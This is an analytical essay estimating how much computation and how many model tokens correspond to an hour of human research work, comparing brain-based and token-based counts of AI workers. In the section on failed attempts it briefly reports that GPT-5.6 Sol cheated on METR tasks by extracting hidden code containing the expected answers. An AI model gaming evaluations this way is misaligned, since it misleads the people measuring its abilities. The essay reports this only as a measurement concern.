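A model processes its whole input in parallel, then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each token passes through the active weights once in both steps. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore gives the same number of FLOP per token for both, apart from attention.

As it reads, the model saves the keys and values of every token. If a later request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse them. A cached token of this kind skips its pass through the weights, but it isn't completely free, because every new token still has to attend to it. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, gives a formula for writing with stored text. For n new tokens after C cached ones, and leaving out a small term for the model's output layer, it is

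2 × N × n + 4 × layers × width × (n × C + n × (n − 1) ÷ 2).

The first part is the usual computation for the weights. The second is the computation for each new token's attention to the cached text and to the new tokens already written.

Suppose Llama 3 405B writes 1,000 tokens with 100,000 earlier tokens cached. Multiplying by the weights takes 8.1×10^14 FLOP and attention takes 8.3×10^14, for a total of about 1.6×10^15. If the model had to read the 100,000 tokens again, it would use another 1.2×10^17 FLOP, about 75 times as much as it used to write the 1,000 tokens.

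| Kind of token | Cost of the weights | Cost of attention, with 100,000 earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | 8.1×10^11 FLOP | 8.3×10^11 FLOP |
| Written | 8.1×10^11 FLOP | 8.3×10^11 FLOP |
| Cached | none | 8.3×10^6 FLOP for each new token |

Counting all 101,000 tokens at the full 2N FLOP each would give 8.2×10^16 FLOP, 50 times the actual computation, while counting only the 1,000 new tokens at that rate would give half the actual amount. Leaving out cached tokens is therefore much the safer shortcut, though it understates the computation needed for work on very long texts.

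Prices don't follow this pattern closely. For Mistral Large 4, Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens, $2.10 per million output tokens and $0.07 per million cached input tokens. Output costs three times as much as input, although the arithmetic per token is about the same.

Much of the difference probably comes from memory. The chips have to load the weights from memory before they can write a token. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes and that a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to load them. In that time, the rack's arithmetic units could in principle run nearly 10,000 tokens through the active weights. A long input can supply thousands of tokens at once, but an answer is generated one token at a time. Providers therefore process tokens for many users together each time they load the weights.

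Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this about triples the writing speed for a given number of users. The large model does arithmetic even for the drafted tokens it rejects, so speculative decoding uses more FLOP per written token but less chip time.

### What outsiders know about closed models

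Epoch AI's range of 50 to 300 billion active parameters for GPT-5 gives 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token. The range is a guess, but OpenAI's traffic provides a rough check. From the number of ChatGPT messages, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 20 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. Dividing the 10^25 FLOP a day available on OpenAI's chips by that number gives 5×10^11 FLOP per token, near the top of the range. This supports the range only weakly, because the estimate of the chips' output could be off by several times, and the division assumes that the chips ran only GPT-5 and that cached or unread input didn't distort the token count.

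Published estimates of the size of models released in 2026 are based on how many facts the models know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on more than 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so its score indicates roughly how many parameters it has. After calibrating the scores on 93 open-weight models, Li estimated about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 236 billion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with an error of about threefold in either direction. Models that refuse to answer some questions may be larger than their scores suggest.

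*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) instead estimates a model's minimum size from how much well-known text it has memorised. The minimum is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The Opus 4.6 minimum is nearly twice Li's estimate for the later Opus 4.8. The models are different, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on either figure.

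Neither method measures how many parameters are active. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than its active count does. If GPT-5.5 did have 4.7 trillion parameters and used the same share per token as Kimi K2.6 or Mistral Large 4, it would have 150 to 230 billion active. But OpenAI could easily have chosen a different share, and Li's margin of error alone would widen the range to 50–700 billion.

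Epoch AI guessed from prices in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, but gave no number. No credible estimate of active parameters seems to be public for any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is still the best available starting point, even though that model is from August 2025.

### FLOP used and FLOP paid for

The 2N rule counts the arithmetic a model performs, but a company has to pay for its chips even when they are waiting for data. The model in the earlier example uses 7.2×10^15 FLOP per researcher-hour. At the 5% to 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed, supplying that much takes chips with a peak capacity of

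7.2×10^15 ÷ 0.30 = 2.4×10^16 FLOP

at the high end of utilisation, or 1.4×10^17 FLOP at the low end.

Chips can do better than this when they process many tokens at once. In the million-token test, each H100 sustained about 5×10^14 FLOP/s, roughly half its peak for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI fitted its model of Kimi K2.6 to 111 test runs of a closely related version and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak when arithmetic was the bottleneck. The average is lower because chips run further below their peak when the model is generating text.

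In the fitted model, a rack of GB200s writes 400,000 tokens a second for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. The rack processes 3.6 million tokens a second when we include the tokens it reads, and computation with the weights alone uses about 32% of its peak FLOP/s. If we counted only the tokens it writes, utilisation would appear to be below 4%.

Numerical precision similarly affects how much hardware is needed, but it doesn't change the count of 2N operations. A chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones, so providers store weights in as few as 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit arithmetic for OpenAI's chips that support it and 8-bit for the rest.

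The shorthand that one H100 equals one brain leaves out both corrections. It compares the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, about 10^15 FLOP/s, to the brain anchor, which is the same size. With 8-bit numbers the peak roughly doubles, so an H100 would equal about two brains. A GB200 reaches about 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and would equal about ten. The anchor is given in FLOP/s without specifying what precision would be enough.

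The shorthand also assumes that the chip works at its peak all the time. Epoch AI's figure of 10^25 FLOP a day from the equivalent of 480,000 H100s comes to

10^25 ÷ (480,000 × 86,400) ≈ 2.4×10^14 FLOP/s

per chip. At that rate it takes about four H100s to supply 10^15 FLOP/s. One brain per chip would give OpenAI 480,000 researchers, compared with 116,000 when we count the FLOP its chips would actually deliver.

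Software that matched the brain would probably also leave chips idle some of the time, so a fair comparison applies the same utilisation to both methods, and utilisation then cancels out of the ratio between them. The brain-based figure of 480,000 researchers assumes peak capacity, while the token-based figure of 58 million already allows for low utilisation. Comparing the two directly would understate the gap as a factor of 120 instead of 500.

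## How many tokens correspond to an hour of human thought?

Estimates of T range from about 4,000 to 48,000 tokens an hour. At these rates, the model with 10^11 active parameters would use between 8×10^14 and 9.6×10^15 FLOP per researcher-hour. Nobody can count the tokens in human thought directly, so each estimate is based on either a measurable rate, such as typing speed, or a guess about how fast people talk to themselves.

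### Typing, reading and thinking speeds

Typing gives the lowest rate. In 2018 a team in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 68 tokens a minute, or about 4,100 an hour. People read faster, averaging about 238 words a minute, or 19,000 tokens an hour.

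Other forecasters try to estimate the speed of thinking itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a deliberately high estimate of 10 tokens a second for everything a person thinks, writes and says. In an interview he gave the rate as 10 words a second, which is a third more tokens. Both men used the rate to estimate how many AI workers a company could run.

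Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day this comes to

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens.

| Basis for the rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 1.1 | 4,100 |
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 75 | 1.7 | 6,000 |
| Average reading | 238 | 5.3 | 19,000 |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 380 | 8.4 | 30,000 |
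| Davidson's 10 tokens per second | 450 | 10 | 36,000 |
| Davidson's 10 words per second | 600 | 13.3 | 48,000 |

The figure of 380 is best treated as an assumption rather than a measurement, because Epoch AI describes no task, group of people or method of counting the words. Epoch AI explains that it wanted a thinking speed because people think much more than they speak or write, so counting only their spoken or written words would probably give too low a number. That reasoning supports a figure above typing speed, but not the choice of 380 over 200 or 1,000.

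The measured speeds have a different problem, which is that nobody spends a whole working day on one of these activities. Eight hours of typing at the average speed would produce about 24,000 words, a third of a novel every day. Suppose instead that a researcher's hour consists of 20 minutes of reading, 10 minutes of typing and 30 minutes of thinking at Aschenbrenner's rate. The total is

20 × 317 + 10 × 68 + 30 × 100 ≈ 10,000 tokens.

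This division of the hour is invented, and it doesn't count the thinking people do while they read or type. Still, the resulting estimate falls well inside the range in the table, and estimates from other plausible divisions would too.

### How much thinking happens in words?

Measuring the speed of thought in words per minute makes most sense if people think in words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes inner speech as the silent conversation with themselves that many people report. Psychologists have found it hard to determine how fast inner speech runs and how often it occurs.

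Korba (1990) asked people to solve verbal problems silently while he recorded the slight muscle activity that accompanies silent speech. Afterwards they reported the clipped, incomplete words that had gone through their heads, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. They would have had to speak more than 4,000 words a minute to say the full statements in the time they had taken to think.

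That is 320,000 tokens an hour, over ten times Epoch AI's figure. This doesn't show that people think 4,000 words a minute, because the participants supplied most of those words later and may have included reasoning they worked out only when asked to explain themselves. The rate also comes from short problems and may not hold for an hour. But the estimate depends heavily on whether we count the clipped words or the full statement. A language model that reasons by writing out its steps arguably produces something closer to the full statement, in which case all the rates in the table could be too low.

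The psychologist Russell Hurlburt interrupts people at random moments and asks what was in their minds. He estimates that he has studied hundreds of people this way. In *What the voice inside your head says about you*, he says that most of us believe our thoughts come in words, and that many of us are wrong. Someone picturing the shape of a graph, for instance, may be making progress on a research problem without producing any inner words.

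People also differ in how much inner speech they report. Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head* describes work by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, who drew on a questionnaire that 1,037 people had answered, with questions such as whether they thought about problems in the form of a conversation with themselves. To compare performance on language tasks, they recruited 47 people from roughly the top fifth of inner-voice scores and 46 from roughly the bottom fifth. If we measured thought by inner speech, a researcher in the bottom fifth would count as thinking less in an hour than an equally productive colleague in the top fifth, so reported inner speech is at best a rough proxy for how much thinking someone does.

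### The claim that people run at 10 bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, avoid the problem of inner words in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) by measuring behaviour. They ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, and express the answer in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely actions carries 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024).

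Take an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

One bit per character is low for a keyboard with dozens of keys because English is very predictable, and a reader who has seen the beginning of a sentence can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore differences such as how hard the typist hits a key, since these don't change the text.

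Slow fingers are an obvious alternative explanation, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. A recent record holder spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. The cube has around 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at a rate of

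65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

He needed only slightly longer to make the moves than for the inspection. If hands were the bottleneck, the moves should have taken far longer. In another contest, the record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes corresponds to about 5 bits per second.

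"About 10 bits per second" is a loose summary of this evidence. Zheng and Meister's full list, compiled from existing studies and competition records, runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading English at 28 to 45 and speech in 17 languages at 39. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics describes the same results as a bottleneck of less than 50 bits per second.

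The conversion from bits to tokens depends on how predictable the tokens are. The blog post *Ultra Instinct* (2025) equates 10 bits per second with one token per second, or 3,600 an hour, by assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely tokens. If ordinary English carries one bit per character, a token carries a little under 4 bits, so the expert typist's 10 bits per second correspond to about 2.7 tokens per second, or 9,600 an hour.

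Zheng and Meister's evidence doesn't rule out the higher rates in the table. By the typist's arithmetic, Epoch AI's 380 words a minute is 32 bits per second and Davidson's 10 words a second is 50. A hard limit of 10 bits per second on thinking in words would make both impossible, but by Zheng and Meister's own figures, people can read at similar rates.

The main objection is that the findings leave out unconscious processes. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The university reported his comments in *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

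Walking matters little for the cost of a researcher-hour, since a researcher's balance doesn't improve the research. Unconscious work on the research problem would matter a good deal. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a way for information to get into the brain. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to the unusual surroundings. Going from edges at all angles to edges within a 40-degree range is a change of only about 2 bits:

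log2(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the brain stores huge amounts of unnoticed visual detail. It is much weaker against the claim that the brain does a lot of unseen work with information it already has. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the measurements do not rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and regards its size as an open empirical question.

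Even without such a stream, we could infer little about the brain's computation from a rate of 10 bits per second. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally plausible moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or ten minutes. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image classifier with 650,000 artificial neurons, which reduces a picture of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories. The answer contains only 10 bits, but the network does a lot of arithmetic to reach it. The slow rate of human behaviour is therefore no evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too high for the brain.

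Zheng and Meister's review supports the assumption that each person has one stream of thought. When two tasks compete, people take longer to start the second. Chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. If people could consciously follow a hundred lines of thought at once, a rate based on a single inner monologue would be a hundred times too low.

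### Does one human token do the work of one model token?

Every rate in the table relies on a further assumption, that a token of human thought and a token from a language model accomplish the same amount. We can make it explicit by adding a conversion factor, k:

T = h × 3,600 × k

where h is the human rate in tokens per second and k is the number of model tokens that do the work of one human token. Using a human rate directly as T sets k to 1.

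Epoch AI itself gives translation as a counterexample, since GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator spends an hour on a difficult 500-word text. At 380 words a minute, the hour counts as 30,000 tokens of thought. A model that translates the text directly reads about 670 tokens and writes roughly as many, if the two languages need similar numbers of tokens. Its total is about 1,300, which makes k about 0.04.

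For programming, k can instead be above 1. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would put k between about 3 and 33. Between the translation example and the top of this range, k differs by a factor of about 750, while the human rates in the table differ by a factor of 12. The estimate therefore depends more on k than on the speed chosen for human thought.

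There are probably several reasons k varies so much. Someone translating a sentence may try several versions before writing one down, while the model has learned to produce a good version almost directly. A programmer, on the other hand, may remember the project well enough to think "same bug as last week" and go to the right file. That short thought relies on a lot of remembered background, and a model that hasn't worked on the project before may have to read thousands of tokens of code to get the same background. Jiang makes a similar point about conversation, where a short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers share so much background.

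The conversion factor also depends on the model used. A human rate of 10 tokens a second gives a T of 36,000 for every model, whether it has 1 billion active parameters or 1 trillion. The formula 2 × N × T would then imply that the smaller model needs a thousandth of the computation per researcher-hour. In practice, it might need many more attempts to finish the same work, or it might never succeed, in which case no number of its tokens would be equivalent to a researcher-hour.

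## How many tokens do AI systems use on work that takes a person an hour?

Another way to estimate T is to give an AI system a task that takes a person an hour and count the tokens it uses. This avoids the conversion factor k, because the count is already in the model's tokens. The results range from about 100,000 tokens an hour for programming tasks to tens of millions for AI research, compared with 4,000 to 48,000 from human word rates. Most of the tokens in the larger counts are text the model had already processed, so the computation rises much less than the token count does.

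### Programming tasks timed against people

Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for GPT-5 is a count of this kind. It comes from software tasks, such as debugging a program, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. With Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's computation per token, an hour's work takes

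10^5 × 10^11 = 10^16 FLOP

at the low end and

10^6 × 6×10^11 = 6×10^17 FLOP

at the high end.

A 2026 forum post's analysis of METR's published data provides a rough check. It found a median cost of $1.29 for GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours, with every token priced at the average of the input and output rates. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, a page of benchmark results from Princeton University, lists those rates as $1.25 and $10 per million tokens. At the average of about $5.60, $1.29 pays for 230,000 tokens, or 115,000 to 230,000 per hour of human work. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, perhaps because it covers only successful runs.

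An hour on these tasks also isn't quite an hour of a researcher's normal work. METR times skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of the tasks. They know no more about the project at the start than the AI system does, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the work. If such an expert could finish a one-hour task in 20 minutes, the same tokens would replace only a third of an hour, and T would triple. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, which are common in research.

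METR gave the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2.7 hours. Dividing 5 million by 2.7 gives 1.9 million tokens an hour, which is probably well above typical use because the limit also had to cover tasks that take a person a whole day, and a run could finish long before reaching it. METR cautions against comparing token counts across models, since the software that connects a model to its tools can change how many tokens each action takes. The software used with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took more tokens than usual.

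### OpenAI's researchers in August 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much its researchers use agents, which are models that work through a task step by step with tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The research organisation as a whole used 24.8 hours of agent time, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labour.

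At $1 per million tokens, $600 pays for 600 million tokens. Spread over the agent-hours, that is

600 million ÷ 24.8 ≈ 24 million tokens per agent-hour.

If every token took a full pass through the model with 10^11 active parameters, an agent-hour would use 4.8×10^18 FLOP, slightly more than a brain-hour.

The price of $1 needs checking, because it is far below the advertised rates. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, gives GPT-5.5's prices as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. But agents mostly process cached text, and *Agentic-imodels* (2026) puts the price of that at roughly a tenth of the input price. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence* breaks down an agent's tokens by type. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026), to give its full title, reports an average task with 2.6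 million cached input tokens, 49,000 new input tokens and 38,000 output tokens. In percentages, this is 96.8% cached, 1.8% new input and 1.4% output. At GPT-5.5's prices, the average per million tokens is

0.968 × $0.50 + 0.018 × $5 + 0.014 × $30 ≈ $1.00.

A price of $1 per million tokens is reasonable for this mix, but it is too high for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input, so the same mix would cost about $0.55 per million tokens.

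A different mix of tokens can also raise the price. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, assumes 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, which brings Claude Opus 4.7 to $3.85 per million tokens. At that price, $600 buys only 156 million tokens, or 6.3 million per agent-hour. Of those, 1.9 million are new, because only 70% are cached. The first mix has 24 million tokens per agent-hour, but it implies less computation because only about 0.8 million of them are new.

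A bigger problem is that the calculation divides a median by an average. The $600 describes the researcher in the middle, while the 24.8 agent-hours include the heaviest users. Average spending must be higher than the median here. If the top tenth spend at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600, the average is at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.

The average is probably much higher. If spending followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with OpenAI's median and 90th percentile, the average would be about $3,800 a day. At $1 per million tokens, that would be about 150 million tokens per agent-hour, six times the first result.

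An agent-hour is also not the same as a researcher-hour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents were running. In an hour, an agent might finish several hours' worth of human work or only pursue an idea that doesn't work. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

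We could instead estimate tokens per hour from how much more the researcher gets done. If agents doubled a researcher's output, $600 would pay for eight extra researcher-hours, at 75 million tokens each. If they quadrupled it, $600 would pay for 24 extra hours, at 25 million tokens each. METR (2026) cites surveys elsewhere in which staff reported gains of around two and four times, but notes that both reports include strong cautions. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so not all the extra hours would be research in the narrow sense.

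Spending has also changed too fast to be a good measure of how much computation an hour of research requires. On OpenAI's chart, as the software developer Simon Willison describes it, median spending was about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. The computation required is very unlikely to have quadrupled over the summer. Researchers probably gave agents more to do, and Willison (2026) guesses that they also gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

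### A research contest and some office work

METR's July 2026 experiment comes closer to measuring research itself. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the estimate of hours on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's estimates of the effort behind past entries.

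METR then ran agents based on six models, spending up to $10,000 on each run. For each model it calculated the budget at which the agent had made as much progress as a person would for the same money. For Claude Opus 4.8 this was $3,300, the price of 22 hours of human work, so the agent's progress up to that point cost an average of $150 per researcher-hour. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments on the chips. That leaves $15 to $45 per researcher-hour for the model, or 15 to 45 million tokens at $1 per million.

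Further progress took far more tokens per researcher-hour. By the end of the run, Opus 4.8 had improved the training time by about 1.5%, equivalent to 24 hours of human work. If the run used its full $10,000, the average rises to between 42 and 125 million tokens per researcher-hour. The experiment has no single rate of tokens per hour because the agent kept spending after it ran out of good ideas.

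The results also depend heavily on how hard the contest is for people. If a 1% improvement took only $1,000 of human work, the budget at which Opus 4.8 matched a person would fall from $3,300 to $120, less than one hour's pay. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the model's speedup, which raises the tokens per hour of usable work by another two thirds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so the experiment gives no value of T for them.

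Token counts for office work are lower. A forum commenter in 2026 roughly estimated that eight hours of analyst work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, or 0.9 to 3.8 million an hour. The commenter looked through a research firm's examples of its own work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards, and judged by eye that eight hours of it cost $7 to $30 in model use. The firm had reported an average price of $0.99 per million tokens, so each dollar corresponds to about a million tokens.

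The firm picked the examples, and it reported much higher overall use, at just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, or about 30 million per working hour. These employees may have been doing much more work than before, or using many tokens on work that came to nothing. Another forum writer had assumed 140 million tokens for a day's work and cut the figure to about 10 million after seeing the examples. That estimate has little data behind it, since one set of examples changed it by a factor of 14.

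### Text the model has already processed

An agent works in turns. It asks to see a file or runs a test, gets the result and decides what to do next. Each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. Suppose a conversation starts with 20,000 tokens, grows by 5,000 each turn and lasts 13 turns, the average in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026). The input adds up to

20,000 + 25,000 + ... + 80,000 = 650,000 tokens.

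The last request contains all the text, 80,000 tokens. The other 570,000 tokens, 88% of the total, are repeats that the provider can read from its cache. The number of repeated tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so long tasks produce very large totals.

Measured cache shares are similar or higher. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, 94.1% of input tokens came from the cache, and only 13 million of the about 186 million tokens in one run were new. Published counts differ in whether they include repeated tokens. *FlowPlan* (2026), for instance, adds up new input, input that the provider stores for later, cached input and output, all with equal weight.

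Since cached tokens skip the weights, the FLOP calculation should leave them out. If 90% of the tokens in OpenAI's agent-hour came from the cache, the computation would be

24 million × 0.10 × 2×10^11 = 4.8×10^17 FLOP,

a tenth of the earlier figure. The table makes the same correction to the other estimates, all for a model with 10^11 active parameters.

| Work | Tokens per hour | FLOP if every token is new | FLOP if 90% are cached |
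|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on programming tasks | 0.1 to 1 million | 2×10^16 to 2×10^17 | 2×10^15 to 2×10^16 |
| Analyst work | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 1.8×10^17 to 7.5×10^17 | 1.8×10^16 to 7.5×10^16 |
| One agent-hour, using the median spending at OpenAI | 24 million | 4.8×10^18 | 4.8×10^17 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, first 22 hours' worth | 15 to 45 million | 3×10^18 to 9×10^18 | 3×10^17 to 9×10^17 |

For GPT-5, either column could be right, because Epoch AI doesn't specify whether its counts include cached tokens. For the other three rows, the last column is better, because they rely on a price of about $1 per million tokens, which only makes sense if most of the tokens were cached. That column still leaves out attention to the cached text, which would about double Llama 3 405B's computation when there are 100,000 earlier tokens. The models in the last three rows may also have more than 10^11 active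 parameters.

Cutting the total number of tokens doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. *Stable Geometry* tested a way of compressing an agent's history that lowered the total from 2.69 to 2.11 million tokens per task. But new input rose from 49,000 to 201,000 tokens, probably because the rewritten text no longer matched the cache. New input and output together, which are the tokens that had to pass through the weights, almost tripled from 86,000 to 240,000. In another experiment, cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), removing 38.4% of the text that an agent received from its tools raised the bill by 6.8%. The agent spent extra turns looking for the missing text.

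### Failed attempts

The tokens in a failed attempt are part of the cost of eventually getting the work done. If each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average

tokens per success = tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

An agent that uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time uses an average of one million tokens per success. This calculation assumes that someone notices each failure and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

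Failed attempts also tend to be longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared agents on bugs that need changes in several places. When OpenAI's Codex failed, it used 32.5% more input tokens and 156% more output tokens than when it succeeded. If a success takes 500,000 tokens, a failure takes 32.5% more and half of all attempts fail, the cost per success becomes

500,000 + 662,500 ≈ 1.16 million tokens.

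The assumption that attempts are independent is less realistic. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose we allow up to six attempts at each task, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. A task it always completes, a mixed task and a task it always fails would then take about 1, 2 and 6 attempts and produce about two successes. That is 4.5 attempts per success, while the formula predicts two. If we knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 would always fail and gave those to a person, we would need only 1.5 attempts per success. A company that learns which tasks its agents can do may therefore use far fewer tokens per success than a benchmark would suggest.

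The number of tokens used per success also depends on what counts as a success, which isn't always obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably.

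Token use varies even between successful runs of the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks ten times and found that the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. That variation would average out over many tasks. A more serious problem is that, in the studies reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, token use depended on the model, the programming language and the software around the model, but only weakly on how difficult experts judged the task to be. If token use also depends only weakly on how long a task takes a person, a T measured on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to another.

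### Help from people

OpenAI reports that in the six months to July 2026, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents' token counts for those tasks therefore don't cover all of the work.

How much to correct for this help depends on what it achieved. Suppose a researcher spends an hour guiding an agent through an eight-hour task. If we subtract that hour, the agent supplied seven hours of work, and its tokens per hour rise by 14%. Subtracting time can understate the help, because a short message can turn a failure into a success. If every intervention did so, fewer than half of the successes would have happened without help, and the tokens per unaided success would be more than double the original figure.

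OpenAI's researchers still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens, so OpenAI's data mostly cover the coding, troubleshooting and monitoring that researchers are willing to hand over. The data are much less useful for estimating how many tokens it would take to replace an hour spent deciding what to work on.

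## How large is the gap, and which assumptions produce it?

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) applies both methods to the same chips. It estimates that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers by the token method and about 100,000 by the brain anchor. Those estimates differ by a factor of 70, although the article reports a gap of about 500. The gap shrinks to about 20 when both counts use the same working day. With other defensible inputs, it ranges from below 1 to more than 10,000.

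### Epoch AI's comparison

The token method needs the number of tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day and the number that make up a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated the daily total in two ways. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by GPT-5's 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens. The other estimate starts from traffic. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed that these averaged 4,000 tokens and that outside developers' use added another quarter:

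4×10^9 × 4,000 × 1.25 = 2×10^13 tokens a day.

A mixture of the two estimates has a median of about 19 trillion tokens. Google's models reportedly processed around 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the total is at least plausible.

For a day of human work, Epoch AI used both its assumed thinking speed and GPT-5's token use on METR's programming tasks.

| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers supported by 19 trillion tokens a day |
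|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining the two estimates gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The logarithmic midpoint of the METR range is about 7.5 million, so the combined estimate depends much more on GPT-5's actual usage than on the speed of human thought.

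The brain anchor gives about 116,000 workers on the same chips. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70. A gap of 500 would require an estimate of 50 million workers, and the summary of Denain and colleagues' article does say that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions". The multiplier and the summary are most likely both left over from an earlier draft with a higher estimate. The running example also has a gap of 500, but that is a coincidence of its round inputs and doesn't support Epoch AI's multiplier.

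The gap of 70 is still too large, because the two counts define a worker differently. A digital worker supplies eight hours of work a day, while the brain calculation keeps each brain running for 24. If the brains also work eight-hour days, the same chips support

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 28,800) ≈ 347,000

of them, and 7 million ÷ 347,000 ≈ 20. Working in FLOP gives the same answer. Seven million workers doing eight hours each share 10^25 FLOP, which leaves 1.8×10^17 FLOP for each hour of work, a twentieth of a brain-hour.

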